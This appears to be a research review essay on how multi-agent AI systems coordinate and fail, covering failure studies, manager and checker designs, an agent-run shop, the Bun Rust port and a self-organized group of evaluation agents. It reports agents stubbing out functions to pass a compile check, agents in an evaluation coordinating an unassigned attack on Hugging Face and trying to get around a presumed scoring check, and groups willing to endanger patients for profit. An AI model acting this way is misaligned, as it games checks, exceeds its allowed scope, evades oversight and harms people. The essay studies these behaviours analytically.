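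### Ninety consultancies

Shen and colleagues also varied the organization. They sampled 90 consultancies at random, each with 3 to 16 agents, and with different mixes of roles and different rules about who could email whom. Some were hierarchies, some had a central hub, some were flat, and some had random links. In each, a share of the agents were told to ignore ethics.

The form of the organization mattered little, though hierarchies and hubs scored slightly lower on both business and ethics. The agents' instructions mattered more. Shen and colleagues found that in every consultancy that no other beat on both scores, either all the agents had been told to ignore ethics or none had. Adding a few agents with that instruction to an ordinary consultancy lowered its ethics score without a proportionate gain in business.

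This supports the single-planner view in one respect. Members with the same instructions got more out of whatever trade-off they made, and members with conflicting instructions wasted effort, as one would expect if Patel is right about shared objectives. However, 90 consultancies is a small sample for so many combinations of size, form and roles, so small effects of structure could easily have gone unnoticed.

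Groups of agents behaved differently from single agents even when every agent had the same instructions. When all the Opus 4.1 agents had permission to ignore ethics, single agents still refused to discharge sepsis patients in ways that endangered their lives, while groups were more willing to do so to save money.

### How groups fail at ordinary tasks

In most work, agents don't have to weigh profit against ethics and only have to get something right. For *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) collected 1,642 traces from seven systems in which agents write programs, solve mathematics problems or carry out errands with online tools. Between 41% and 87% of the attempts failed, depending on the system. The models were GPT-4, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and two open models, so the results describe agents from early 2025 or earlier.

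Six experts read 150 of the traces, which averaged more than 15,000 lines each, and worked out a list of 14 kinds of failure. OpenAI's o1 model then labelled the full collection. The 14 percentages that Cemri and colleagues report add up to 100, so they appear to be shares of all recorded failures, not of runs:

| Category | Share | Most common kinds |
|---|---|---|
| System design | 44.2% | Repeating finished steps (15.7%), not recognizing when to stop (12.4%), disobeying the task's requirements (11.8%) |
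| Misalignment between agents | 32.3% | Acting against one's own reasoning (13.2%), drifting off the task (7.4%), assuming instead of asking (6.8%) |
| Checking the result | 23.5% | Checking wrongly (9.1%), checking too little or not at all (8.2%), stopping early (6.2%) |

One group of agents, for example, wrote a chess program. The reviewers approved it because the code compiled, and never checked it against the rules of chess. In another case, an agent in charge of a phone service knew what format usernames needed but didn't tell its supervisor. The supervisor didn't ask, and the logins kept failing. Nobody planned the failures, and either agent could have prevented them with one message.

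Failures like the one with the username are rare in this collection, where withheld information and ignored advice together make up less than 3% of failures. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) later classified 3,211 failed runs and also found that poor information sharing was among the rarest labels. That seems to contradict Shen and colleagues, who found that ignored warnings were a main cause of the groups' behaviour. The tasks may explain the difference, since an agent solving a mathematics problem seldom has a moral objection to pass on. The labels may also miss such cases. Cemri and colleagues point out that missing information looks much the same whether an agent withheld it, ignored it or lost it from its context.

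Many of the more common failures, such as repeating a step or acting against its own reasoning, could also happen to an agent working alone. Cemri and colleagues did not label single agents' attempts at the same tasks, so the shares they report don't measure how much of the trouble comes from working in a group. The study is also weak evidence about how often agents overwrite each other's work. None of its 14 kinds of failure covers this, and several of the systems leave little room for it because their agents take turns in a conversation or pass work from one to the next.

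The shares also depend on who labels the failures. In Cemri and colleagues' tests, the o1 model's labels matched the human experts' well. But *MAESTRO* (2026), a set of tests for multi-agent systems, found that AI judges can disagree about the cause of a failure even when they see the same answer and use the same definitions. Some of the labels may not describe failures at all. When *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied the same list of labels to agents running on Gemini 3 Flash, repeated steps turned up in 71% of successful runs and 59% of failed ones, so some repetition may be how an agent explores a problem.

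### The model or the organization?

Cemri and colleagues argue that many of these failures come from how people design the group, and conjecture that better models alone will not remove them. The INSEAD working paper sorts these failures into general problems of organizing, which supports their argument. But categories broad enough to fit any organization will fit almost any list of failures. It would be stronger evidence if human firms and groups of agents had the most trouble with the same problems.

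Cemri and colleagues' own data allow a better test, because they ran two open models in two systems that simulate software companies. ChatDev works through conversations between pairs of agents, such as a chief executive and a programmer. MetaGPT works like an assembly line with written procedures. The numbers are failures in 100 runs:

| Failure | Qwen2.5, ChatDev | Qwen2.5, MetaGPT | CodeLlama, ChatDev | CodeLlama, MetaGPT |
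|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeating steps | 96 | 35 | 97 | 99 |
| Not recognizing when to stop | 94 | 3 | 97 | 76 |
| Restarting the conversation | 2 | 0 | 50 | 9 |
| Drifting off the task | 9 | 0 | 76 | 57 |
| Stopping early | 1 | 47 | 25 | 26 |

How the agents are organized matters. With Qwen2.5, moving from ChatDev to MetaGPT nearly eliminated the runs in which agents didn't know when to stop, though they now often stopped too early. But the model matters at least as much. In ChatDev, CodeLlama drifted off the task in 76 runs and Qwen2.5 in only 9. CodeLlama, a small model, had about eight recorded failures per run there, compared with three for Qwen2.5. Weak models therefore strongly affect the overall shares, and a collection made with stronger models could have quite different ones.

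Recurring failures in the same system also don't fit well with the idea that chance meetings decide what an organization does. *Efficient Failure Management for Multi-Agent Systems with Reasoning Trace Representation* (2026) sets out to show that failures within one fixed system often fall into a few recurring types, so engineers can learn from past ones. When 94 out of 100 runs fail in the same way, anyone who knows the system could have predicted the failure, even though nobody intended it.

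### What the repairs achieved

Cemri and colleagues tried to repair two of the systems without changing the model. In AG2, a student agent and an assistant solved 200 mathematics problems together. In one repair, the researchers gave both agents clearer instructions and told them to check their answers. In the other, they replaced the two agents with a problem solver, a coder and a verifier, and let only the verifier end the discussion.

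In ChatDev, a product officer agent sometimes ended discussions before the group had dealt with all the requirements. One fix rewrote the instructions so that only the senior agent in a conversation could end it. The other changed the structure so that work went back for revision until the chief technology officer confirmed that the programmers had answered every review, or until it reached a maximum number of rounds.

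| Tasks solved | Original | Clearer instructions | New structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG2, mathematics, GPT-4 | 84.8% | 89.8% | 85.5% |
| AG2, mathematics, GPT-4o | 84.3% | 89.0% | 88.8% |
| ChatDev, 32 programs | 25.0% | 34.4% | 40.6% |
| ChatDev, HumanEval coding problems | 89.6% | 90.3% | 91.5% |

Clearer instructions helped in every case. A new structure helped ChatDev most and made no reliable difference to AG2 with GPT-4, so the same kind of repair can work for one model and fail for another. The largest gain, from 25.0% to 40.6%, was an increase from 8 working programs to 13, which chance alone could produce. Even with the new structure, ChatDev failed on 19 of the 32 programs, which ranged from a two-player chess game to a body mass index calculator.

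## Does a manager agent or a fixed procedure keep choices planned?

The two repairs to ChatDev show two ways of holding a group of agents to a plan. One gave a senior agent the last word, and the other sent work back until it passed a check. A company can also let its agents work separately or discuss the task as equals. The four designs differ in who sets the plan, who may change it and what happens when two agents disagree:

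| Design | Who sets the plan | Who may change it | When two agents disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent agents | Each agent, for its own attempt | Each agent | Nobody compares their answers, so both may end up in the result |
| Peers | The group, as it talks | Any agent that persuades the others | They debate for several rounds, then agree or vote |
| Manager with workers | The manager | The manager, between rounds of work | The manager decides |
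| Fixed sequence with checks | A planner, before the work starts | Nobody during the work | A checker can reject the work, and a person settles what remains |

Rows further down the table have more of the plan in place before work begins, so one would expect more deliberate choices. But a plan made earlier is based on less information, and a manager or checker can judge only what is in its context.

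### What a manager adds

In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared single agents with groups of independent agents, groups of peers, managed groups, and a hybrid in which managed workers can also message one another. They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks, in 260 combinations of model, design and task. Every design had the same instructions and tools, and roughly the same total amount of computing, which the agents in a group had to share.

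The table shows how much better or worse the groups did than a single agent on five of the six sets, as a percentage of the single agent's success rate:

| Task | Single agent's success rate | Independent | Peers | Manager |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% | +75% | +81% |
| Finding information on the web | 31.8% | −35% | +9% | 0% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | −11% | +6% | −1% |
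| Repairing software | 52.2% | −15% | −5% | −3% |
| Crafting objects in Minecraft | 56.8% | −70% | −42% | −50% |

On the sixth set, command-line tasks, managed groups did 19% worse than single agents. That set and the software-repair set had only 20 tasks for each combination, so small differences on them mean little.

A manager helped most in financial analysis because the work divides cleanly. One worker read the news, another read company filings, a third assessed the effect on operations, and the manager combined their findings. In Minecraft, each step depends on the one before. A single agent looked up the recipe for a wall, placed six blocks and crafted the wall. A managed group split this work among a researcher, an inventory checker and a crafter, although only the crafter had anything useful to do. Planning more than the single agent did used up effort that the group needed for the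 task.

The study's most striking figures are about how errors spread. From the traces, Kim and colleagues estimated how much extra work failures of coordination cause, with a single agent counted as 1. They arrived at 17.2 for independent agents, 7.8 for peers, 5.1 for the hybrid and 4.4 for groups with a manager. It would be easy to conclude that independent agents make 17 times as many mistakes, but that isn't what the figure measures. A simpler ratio divides the share of tasks a group fails by the share a single agent fails, and Kim and colleagues put it at only about 1.1 to 1.3. Their published average success rates give even smaller differences:

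- independent agents: 63.0% / 53.4% = 1.18
- manager: 53.7% / 53.4% = 1.01
- peers: 52.3% / 53.4% = 0.98

So a manager contained errors better than peers did during the work, but managed groups didn't finish more tasks. The larger figures also did not predict success once Kim and colleagues controlled for a group's other features. Because the study gives one figure per design for all tasks, we can't tell from it on which tasks a manager contained errors best.

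The kinds of error are more informative. Independent agents failed to use something already established, such as a fact or a relationship, at a rate of 24.1%, compared with 11.2% for peers and 8.3% for groups with a manager. A group in Shen and colleagues' news task lost the limit on misinformation this way. A manager that still has such a limit in its context can notice that a worker dropped it, but may not look for it if the manager left it out of the workers' instructions.

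Coordination adds turns. A single agent took about 7 turns per task, while a group of peers took 26 and a managed group took 28. Kim and colleagues conclude that, with a fixed budget, each agent has too little left to reason with once there are more than three or four agents. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) puts the best number of agents for building web applications near eight. But it measures tokens per agent, which can fall simply because each agent has less to do, and total token use kept rising.

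The study's firmest result is that adding agents tends to hurt performance once a single agent solves more than about 45% of the tasks. Its newest models date from 2025, and stronger models will pass 45% on more kinds of work. Unless the threshold moves too, companies will have fewer reasons to build a group of agents.

### Can a model learn to organize?

People chose the design of Kim and colleagues' groups. In *The Era of Agentic Organization*, Chi, Dong and colleagues (2025) instead trained a model to choose how to divide each question. The organizer and its workers are instances of the same model. At any point the organizer can hand a subquestion to a worker ("fork") and later ask for the answer ("join"). It keeps working in between and waits only if the worker hasn't finished.

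Suppose the organizer writes 100 tokens and then gives a worker a subquestion that takes 300 tokens to answer. While the worker answers, the organizer writes another 200 tokens, then waits for as long as 100 more would take. It reads the answer and finishes in 50 tokens. The job takes as long as writing 450 tokens in a row, whereas a single instance working alone would have to write 650.

Chi and colleagues began by having GPT-4o write examples of forking and joining. It nearly always used one of two patterns, so they added random ones to give the model more to explore. They then let the model practise and rewarded it by

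accuracy + λ × min(η/c, τ)/τ,

where *c* is the number of agents available, η the average number of busy workers, τ a cap and λ the weight of the whole bonus. If there are four agents, an average of 1.5 workers are busy and the cap is 0.5, the model gets three-quarters of the bonus. It gets all of it with an average of two busy workers and nothing extra for more. The cap is there because keeping workers busy is easier than answering correctly, so the model might otherwise collect its reward that way. Answers in the wrong format received a fixed penalty instead.

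The trained model was more accurate on mathematics than a method that combines several full attempts run in parallel, and it needed 28% fewer sequential steps. That figure is a theoretical minimum, so real waiting times could differ. After training only on number puzzles, the model also divided up kinds of tasks it had not been trained on.

A structure like this is more like a firm's routine than a plan made for the question at hand. During training, the model tries several ways of organizing the same question, and the method strengthens those that receive more reward than the others. Options are therefore compared against an objective, but before the model meets a new question. Chi and colleagues did not compare ways of dividing the new question, and the organizer may not have either. Like a routine, the learned habit proved itself in the past and now runs without anyone reconsidering it.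 Allison used routines of this kind as an alternative to the unitary actor when he explained the Cuban blockade.

For any one question, the organizer writes out each subquestion before a worker starts on it, so it intends every handover. It doesn't have to intend the overall pattern, since it can assign the next subquestion after reading the last answer. Experienced human managers also divide work by habit, and people still call this planning, which seems right if the managers would notice when the habit doesn't suit the case. The bonus for keeping workers busy is a reason to doubt that the organizer would notice, because it may divide a question only because dividing was rewarded in training.

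### Rivals with a veto

Vijayaraghavan, Jayachandran and colleagues (2026), in *If You Want Coherence, Orchestrate a Team of Rivals*, take nearly the opposite approach and fix the sequence in advance. They describe a system of more than 50 agents that their company, Isotopes AI, runs for work such as financial analysis:

1. A planner writes the plan and lists what an acceptable result has to satisfy.
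2. The user approves both.
3. Other agents write the code and run it.
4. Critics compare the result with the list. Any critic can reject it, and the team then tries again under the same plan.
5. If the team keeps failing, or the critics contradict one another, the system asks a person.

Ordinary program code, not a language model, determines which step comes next. Agents still choose how to do the work, but they can't skip the check or declare their own work finished.

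Patel expects a firm of AI copies to be coherent because they all share the same aims. Vijayaraghavan and colleagues give their agents a common goal but opposing incentives. The planner pushes for a complete result, the agents doing the work push for a practical one, and the critics push for a correct one. The result has to satisfy all of them. In Shen and colleagues' sampled consultancies, combining members who had conflicting instructions wasted effort. Opposing incentives may work better in Vijayaraghavan and colleagues' system because the planner settles the criteria before the other agents start.

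Several critics should catch more errors than one because each catches some that the others miss. If three critics each catch 60% of errors and miss them independently, together they catch 1 − 0.4³, or about 94%, but if they all miss the same errors, they catch only 60%. Isotopes therefore uses models from different developers for writing and for checking. But Kim and colleagues found that on web research, managed groups of mixed models scored 12.6 percentage points lower than groups made up only of strong models, though none of the groups had critics of this kind.

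Vijayaraghavan and colleagues describe in detail a case where the system had to match nine invoices from three suppliers against a company's recorded expenses. The critics flagged missing invoice numbers, dates and amounts, and the team needed four attempts at one supplier's invoices and two at each of the others'. It matched eight invoices and correctly reported that payment of the ninth was still pending. The case shows that the loop can work when someone can list the required fields beforehand, but not whether the fixed order, the vetoes or the mix of models made the difference, or whether a single agent would have done as well.

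The company also reports that in 522 customer sessions, its critics caught over 90% of errors before users saw them, at an extra cost of 38.6%. This rate can include only errors that somebody eventually found. Another main feature of the design is keeping raw data away from the agents, but the paper leaves measuring whether this reduces their mistakes to future work.

The paper cites better evidence that a hierarchy limits the damage from faulty agents. Huang and colleagues put faulty agents into groups and found that performance fell by 5.5% in hierarchies and by 10.5% and 23.7% in two other structures.

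### A shop with a manager

Anthropic and Andon Labs tried both a manager and a fixed procedure in the San Francisco shop. In the first phase, one agent, Claudius, ran the shop for about a month and lost money. The second phase added a chief executive agent, Seymour Cash, which could set targets such as selling 100 items in a week. Claudius also had to check prices and delivery times before quoting them. Customers paid more and waited longer, but the shop's promises became more realistic. Anthropic counts such procedures among the changes that helped most, but says the chief executive "wasn't much help".

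Anthropic attributes this to Seymour Cash and Claudius running on the same model and so having many of the same blind spots. Some mornings, the staff found that the two had spent the night exchanging messages about "eternal transcendence". The manager also made an arithmetic error in a message about revenue. It set a target of $15,000, gave the total so far as $2,649.20 and calculated that $12,287.25 remained, when the correct figure was $12,350.80.

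A third agent, Clothius, did better. It designed and ordered custom goods such as T-shirts and stress balls, many of which sold at a decent profit, while Claudius concentrated on food and drinks. Anthropic thinks this clear separation of roles was part of the reason. The 1972 simulation gives the idea some support, because its organizations resolved problems more often when each problem could go to only one choice. But the explanation is still a guess, since so much else in the shop was changing.

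Andon Labs' 2026 shop and café have lead agents and sub-agents, but their goals are still open-ended. Lichtenberg reports that Petersson told a conference audience that the AI does better in simpler operations. Vending machines work best, while the café and shop, which involve baristas, contractors and city regulators, are messier. These complicated businesses have the more elaborate organization, yet Petersson says the agents struggle with them. His account is believable because he has every reason to praise his company's agents.

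### A port with a test suite

Bun, a set of tools for running and building JavaScript programs, is a very different case. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes how agents translated its 535,496 lines of code from the programming language Zig to Rust in 11 days in May. They ran in about 50 workflows, with up to 64 instances of Claude running at once and one engineer supervising. Jarred Sumner created Bun and is describing his own project, done with an unreleased model from his employer, Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025. He puts the cost at about $165,000 and guesses that three engineers would have needed a year.

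Much of the planning came before the translation. Sumner spent three hours discussing with Claude how to translate Zig patterns into Rust, and Claude turned the discussion into a guide. Agents also drew up a table of how long the program has to keep each piece of data in memory. Sumner tried the process on three files before starting on all 1,448. For each file, one agent wrote the Rust version, two others looked for mistakes, and a fourth corrected them. The reviewers saw the change but not the writer's reasoning, and had instructions to assume the code was wrong.

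The agents still acted in unplanned ways. Two minutes into the full run, agents sharing one copy of the code began using commands that set aside or erased one another's unfinished work. Later, when Sumner asked for code that compiles, meaning code the computer can turn into a working program, agents replaced some troublesome functions with empty ones. He dealt with both problems by changing the procedure instead of repairing the code by hand. He banned the commands and told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it.

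The agents then worked through about 16,000 compiler errors and a test suite with more than a million checks. Within two days of the first full run, the number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23. Sumner merged the new version when every test passed on all six platforms.

Even so, the port introduced 19 known faults, which Sumner says the team has since fixed. In one, an agent wrote 64 as a temporary value where the original code's value was 2,048, and noted that a later phase would supply the right one. This cut the number of long file names that Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272, and some real projects reached the new limit. Nobody had decided to lower the limit, and the tests didn't detect the change. Willison (2026) found the new version's number, 1.4.0, in his own copy of Anthropic's Claude Code. This supports Sumner's claim that the company already ships the Rust port,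 but it doesn't show how well the port works.

### Does a checkable target explain the difference?

The ability to check software explains some of the difference, but a shop's profit can be checked too. The checks differ in how quickly and precisely they locate a mistake. A compiler error points to the faulty line within minutes, so another agent can start on it at once. A weekly loss doesn't show which discount caused it, or whether the discount won a customer who will come back. The procedure that helped Claudius gave the shop a check closer to a compiler's, since an agent can compare a quoted price with a supplier's price before the sale.

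A check also has to cover what the owner wants. Code full of empty functions can pass a check that it compiles, and a shop can meet a target of 100 sales by selling at a loss. A checkable target doesn't make a group of agents better than a single agent, either. In Kim and colleagues' software repair tasks, tests determined whether the agents succeeded, and every group design did slightly worse than one agent alone.

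The port had several other advantages. Nearly every design question was already settled in the Zig code, so the agents rarely had to decide what Bun should do. They ran on a newer model than the San Francisco shop did, an expert watched them for most of the 11 days, and no customers were trying to talk them into giving things away. Anthropic could separate these causes better by running the port again without the test suite, or by adding a check on every transaction a shop agent makes. The existing accounts suggest that one person could supervise so much work because of the test suite. But the plan came mostly from Sumner and Bun's earlier developers, who had made most of the important choices before the agents started.

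### When the plan records the workers' choice

Structure can limit which jobs a worker takes, define when work is finished and give someone the power to stop it. This only works if someone can describe a good result beforehand. In the San Francisco shop, the manager had nearly the same vague goal as its worker, so adding it produced more targets and approvals but didn't clarify what a good decision was.

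Approvals can also make a choice look more planned than it was. Seymour Cash, the manager, approved most of Claudius's requests for lenient treatment of customers, so Claudius usually decided who got a concession and the approval only recorded that decision. Frequent approval alone doesn't prove this, since a good worker may request only what the manager would want anyway. But Seymour Cash had ordered discipline on prices and then approved hundreds of exceptions, so Claudius's requests probably affected the choices more than the manager's policy did.

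Workers also decide whatever the manager leaves out. Vijayaraghavan and colleagues give the example of two agents, one of which assumes that the financial year ends in December and the other that it ends in March. The manager receives the comparison of annual results it asked for, but it can't notice the conflict unless the workers mention their assumptions. Their own design has a similar gap. If a team succeeds on its third attempt, the planner receives the approved result but not the two failures. If the team switched methods along the way, the result would still match the plan, even though the team chose the method. The system does save the full state of every agent after each phase, so someone could still discover the switch.

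Kim and colleagues' tests of groups mixing weak and strong models come closest to directly comparing managers with workers. On web research, weak managers with strong workers did better than strong managers with weak workers in all three model families. With Claude models, groups with a weak manager and strong workers scored 42%, compared with 32% when every member was strong. If the managers had been making the decisive choices, we would expect the opposite. But most of the work in web research is searching, and a manager may matter more when the hard part is deciding what to look for.

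A company could run the same comparison on its own agents by changing only the plan, then only the workers. If the result changes only when the workers are replaced, the workers are making the choice, regardless of the manager's plan.

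## What do agents do when no one has organized them?

If a company removes both the manager and the fixed procedure, any remaining order has to come from the agents themselves. Researchers have studied this in simple games, where they control everything the agents see. In July 2026 it also happened by accident, when about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found one another.

### Agreeing on a name

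In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) had language models play a naming game. In the standard version, the population is 24 copies of one model. At each step, the program pairs two of them at random, and each picks a letter from the same list of ten without seeing the other's pick. Both gain 100 points if the letters match and lose 50 if they don't. Each agent sees only its own last five rounds and is instructed to maximize its own points. Nobody tells the agents that they belong to a population, and nothing rewards the population for agreeing.

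The populations agreed anyway. With three of the four models, all the agents were using the same letter by about the 15th round, while Llama 2, the least advanced, took longer. Populations of up to 200 agents needed a similar number of rounds. The choice was almost purely emergent, since each agent only tried to match its current partner.

If the agents treated all letters alike, each letter should win about equally often. Ashery and colleagues cut the list to two letters, Q and M, and checked whether agents without any history preferred one. They then let populations play 40 times with each model:

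| Model | First picks of the eventual favourite | Runs the favourite won (of 40) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 48.7% | 40 |
| Llama 3.1 | 50.8% | 40 |
| Llama 2 | 50.1% | 36 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50.2% | 26 |

Llama 3 agents picked M slightly less than half the time at first, yet M won every run. The result for Claude is much weaker. Its split was 26 to 14, and a fair coin would give a split at least that uneven about 8% of the time.

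The favourite wins because of how agents react to failure. After a successful first round, an agent almost always repeats its letter, and after a failed one it almost always switches. The two letters are still about equally likely in the second round, but not in the third. If a Llama 3.1 agent failed in both of its first two rounds, it returns to M in the third round 85% of the time after playing M and then Q, but returns to Q only 45% of the time after playing Q and then M. Averaged over the eight most likely histories, M gets 56% of the picks. M then turns up in more successful rounds, more agents keep it, and its lead grows until everyone uses it.

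Ashery and colleagues conclude that a group can have a bias that its members lack. That is true of members with no history, but an agent that has failed twice already treats the letters differently. The bias is therefore present in every copy, and a test of first picks misses it. A company that wants to predict what its agents will settle on would have to test them with the histories they will have at work. Even that can mislead, because anyone who relied on the Llama 3.1 agents' second picks would have wrongly predicted Q.

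Some conventions were also easy to overturn. When 48 Llama 3 agents had settled on Q, one agent that always played M was enough to convert the rest. But when 24 Llama 2 agents had settled on M, it took 16 agents that always played Q to convert the others.

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, object that the models may have learned about such games from their training data, and that nobody can distinguish this from a convention that really emerged. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) answers that the strength and direction of the bias vary from model to model. This answer is more convincing about which letter wins than about why the agents agree at all. A model that has read about the game may know that players are supposed to converge, but that wouldn't explain a preference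 for M, and populations also developed favourites among random six-character strings. The objection matters less for an organization, since an agent that learned in training to look for a shared convention will probably look for one at work too.

### When agents have to differ

Agents that have to agree on a letter only need to choose the same one, but many tasks require agents to do different things. In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Riedl (2025) had ten copies of GPT-4.1 play a game in which each names a whole number, and the numbers have to add up to a hidden target. The agents don't know how many others are playing or what the others guess. After each round, they learn only whether the total was too high or too low.

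Suppose the target is 254 and ten agents each say 25. The total of 250 is too low, so all ten go up to 26. That makes 260, which is too high, so all ten go back down. They can reach 254 if four of them say 26 and six stay at 25, but nobody can tell them which four.

Riedl wanted to find out when such a group is more than a collection of individuals. One of his tests asks whether the group's error predicts its next error better than the members' separate guesses do:

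S = I(Vₜ; Vₜ₊₁) − Σₖ I(Xₖ,ₜ; Vₜ₊₁).

Here Vₜ is the group's error in round *t*, Xₖ,ₜ is how far member *k*'s guess was from an equal share of the target, and I(A; B) is the number of bits of information A gives about B. Suppose two agents each pick high or low at random, a round succeeds if they differ, and the same result always recurs in the next round. The current result then gives one bit about the next result, but neither agent's pick alone gives any, so S = 1. If instead the agents always make the same pick, and that pick is also the result in both rounds, the current result and each agent's pick all give one bit, so S = 1 − 2 = −1. A positive score indicates a pattern that appears only when the members are considered together.

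Riedl ran 200 groups under each of three sets of instructions. The first contained only the rules of the game. The second also gave each agent a persona with a job, a personality and values. The third added an instruction to think about what the other agents might do. Under all three, the groups scored above zero after corrections for bias. But only about 3.5% of groups passed the test individually at the usual 5% threshold, which is no more than chance would produce. The finding therefore depends on pooling many groups.

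The instructions made a clearer difference to how much the guesses of three agents together reveal about the group's next error. This was close to zero with the rules alone or with personas. It was clearly positive when the agents were told to think about the others, and they also settled into more distinct roles. So whoever writes the instructions can make roles more likely to form without deciding which agent gets which role.

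However, the groups' success rates did not differ significantly between the three sets of instructions. Riedl found that groups did better when their members were aligned and also contributed different things, but neither predicted success alone. The extra instruction may have helped by encouraging this combination, but its estimated effect narrowly missed statistical significance. Larger groups did worse. Each additional member cut the odds of success by about 8%, which makes the odds for 15 agents about 63% lower than for three. Agents can also think too much about the others. Some running on Qwen3, a reasoning model, got stuck deliberating endlessly about how to coordinate. The evidence comes from one game, and Riedl did not test whether a group does better than one agent alone.

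### A project that nobody assigned

On 8 July 2026, OpenAI started a cybersecurity evaluation with tens of thousands of agents, each with its own task and budget. OpenAI meant them to work in isolation. But by 13 July, about 1,200 of them had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on a shared message board, and about 700 had joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

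The fullest account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). The researchers, from the AI safety organizations METR and Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI and found that about 95% of the agents involved ran on one internal model. The agents were therefore close to the firm of copies that Patel imagines, except that nobody had given them a common goal.

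The agents organized themselves. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed, and they wanted a passing score anyway. The main message board began with one agent's request for help, and within three hours 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. The agent that started the board passed its notes to a newcomer with the same task and a larger budget. The newcomer decided to delegate and sent hundreds of assignments to other agents, who often passed parts of the work on. Wijk and colleagues estimate that this coordinator sent about 10% of all assignments during the periods when it was active. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had at some point received work that traced back to the coordinator, though with so small a sample the true share could be anywhere from about 17% to 48%.

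Some agents even put the group ahead of their own tasks, showing much more loyalty than human firms get by spending a lot of money on bonuses and supervision. They volunteered for experiments that could ruin their chances of passing, because the results would help others. One agent promised to take part, then tried to postpone by two hours, but gave in after another agent urged it to keep its word.

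The agents also developed rules for shared resources, with labels such as HOLD, VETO, owner and STOP. When a shared file disappeared and its owner didn't respond, a teammate had a copy but hesitated because only the owner was supposed to write there. It looked up how the group had handled an earlier case, announced a countdown to give others time to veto, and then put its copy in place. The owner later thanked it. Another agent allowed only about 40 seconds for vetoes and went ahead when nobody replied. A third found that someone had changed shared work despite its HOLD. Like the locks that Cursor tried, these rules were weak because agents could ignore them.

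### Who chose the attack?

OpenAI had not assigned the attack, though an observer who saw only the assignments and the rules might conclude that the group had planned it. The coordinator with the hundreds of assignments was mostly working on other projects. Early on 11 July, a different agent discovered something that made the attack look promising, and another agent confirmed it. Hundreds then left other work to join, and the share of active agents taking part rose from about 20% to over 90%. New coordinators emerged along the way and divided the work into what the agents called lanes.

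Wijk and colleagues examined the reasons given by 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour. Only 25 cited an assignment or a division of labour, while 97 hoped to learn how the evaluation scored their work. The categories overlap, and AI agents sorted the reasons without a detailed check by the investigators. Still, most of these agents seem to have joined because of what they read, without anyone telling them to. Many had no clear idea how the attack would help and hoped something useful would turn up.

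That is close to the garbage can model, in which a solution can attract people before anyone knows which problem it solves. The agents also moved together, much as participants do in the 1972 program. But the agents judged the new project by a common aim, which the simulated participants could not do. One agent concluded that the attack mattered more than its current project. Each agent made that comparison separately, if at all, while watching the others leave, whereas a single planner would have made it once for the whole group before moving hundreds of agents.

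Having a shared aim also did not stop the agents from making the same mistake. They believed the evaluation strictly checked how they had reached their answers, and much of their joint work was an attempt to get around that check. As far as Wijk and colleagues know, OpenAI had no such check. Hundreds of near-identical agents spent days on an obstacle that apparently did not exist, which fits Hadfield and Koh's warning about correlated errors.

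The attack's end was no more planned than its beginning. At about 01:30 on 12 July, many of the agents stopped running at once, including the attack's main coordinators. Wijk and colleagues don't know why, though they suspect that an outside process ended the runs. Activity on the attack dropped sharply, but the attack had also produced little that helped the agents with their scores. Nobody can tell whether the group would have kept going without its coordinators if the attack had been more useful, or would have given up even if they had stayed.

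The group was thus fairly deliberate in how it divided the work and much less so in what it worked on. However, the investigators relied heavily on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack, to read the material. These agents made mistakes, and Wijk and colleagues worry that the agents' summaries may have exaggerated how well the group coordinated. OpenAI also limited the scope of the investigation, which did not cover whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern or how training had produced it.

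### What carries over to a firm

An estimated 30–40% of the evaluation's tasks were impossible to complete as instructed. An agent with such a task has little to lose by looking for help elsewhere, whereas a purchasing agent that can order the boxes has no need to. The incident therefore shows that agents can divide work and make rules without a manager, but not how often they would do so in a firm where most tasks are possible. The investigators also studied only agents that had reached the message board, a small part of the tens of thousands that OpenAI launched, so the figure of over 90% is weak evidence of what a typical agent would do.

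But firms also assign impossible tasks, such as arranging delivery by a date that no supplier can meet. They usually do this by mistake, as did the designers of this evaluation. Firms also give agents shared channels on purpose. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) recreated the situation on a small scale, with half of the agents unable to finish their tasks and no rule against messaging. Listing a shared board in one line of the configuration was enough for the agents to start coordinating on it.

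Training may matter as much as the task. An OpenAI researcher told the investigators that the agents had learned to collaborate with other agents in certain cases. In another reproduction, *OpenAI-HuggingFace* (2026), agents contacted one another much more often once their instructions said that they had been trained to collaborate. The evidence is crude, as the paper admits, but it suggests that the agents in July were not entirely unorganized. Their developers may have already given them a tendency to collaborate, and a firm that buys models trained this way would get the same tendency.

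Coordination may also bring the agents very little. In *The Mechanics of a Swarm*, Lütje (2026) analysed an earlier incident in which agents from an OpenAI evaluation on timed research questions wrote thousands of pages on a public wiki between May and July 2026. The agents converged on common formats within a day, but among the 510 runs whose progress Lütje could reconstruct, those with more coordination did not reliably get further. The wiki has no record of which answers were correct, so the analysis could have missed a real benefit. Wijk and colleagues are more positive about the July group. They judge that it reached several milestones that even a long-running single agent probably would not have, although nobody ran a single agent for comparison.

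In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) gave groups of agents a field of research, access to papers and tools, and a standing instruction to make correct, useful progress without stopping. Within weeks, the agents had written research notes, draft papers and formal proofs in five areas, with some of the results coming from GPT-5.6 Sol. The two researchers found no major scientific error in the parts they have checked themselves, but they estimate that a full review would take them months. The agents chose their own ideas, but people set the field and required a fresh agent to review every result, so the agents were still loosely organized.

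## Would complete records show why a choice was made?

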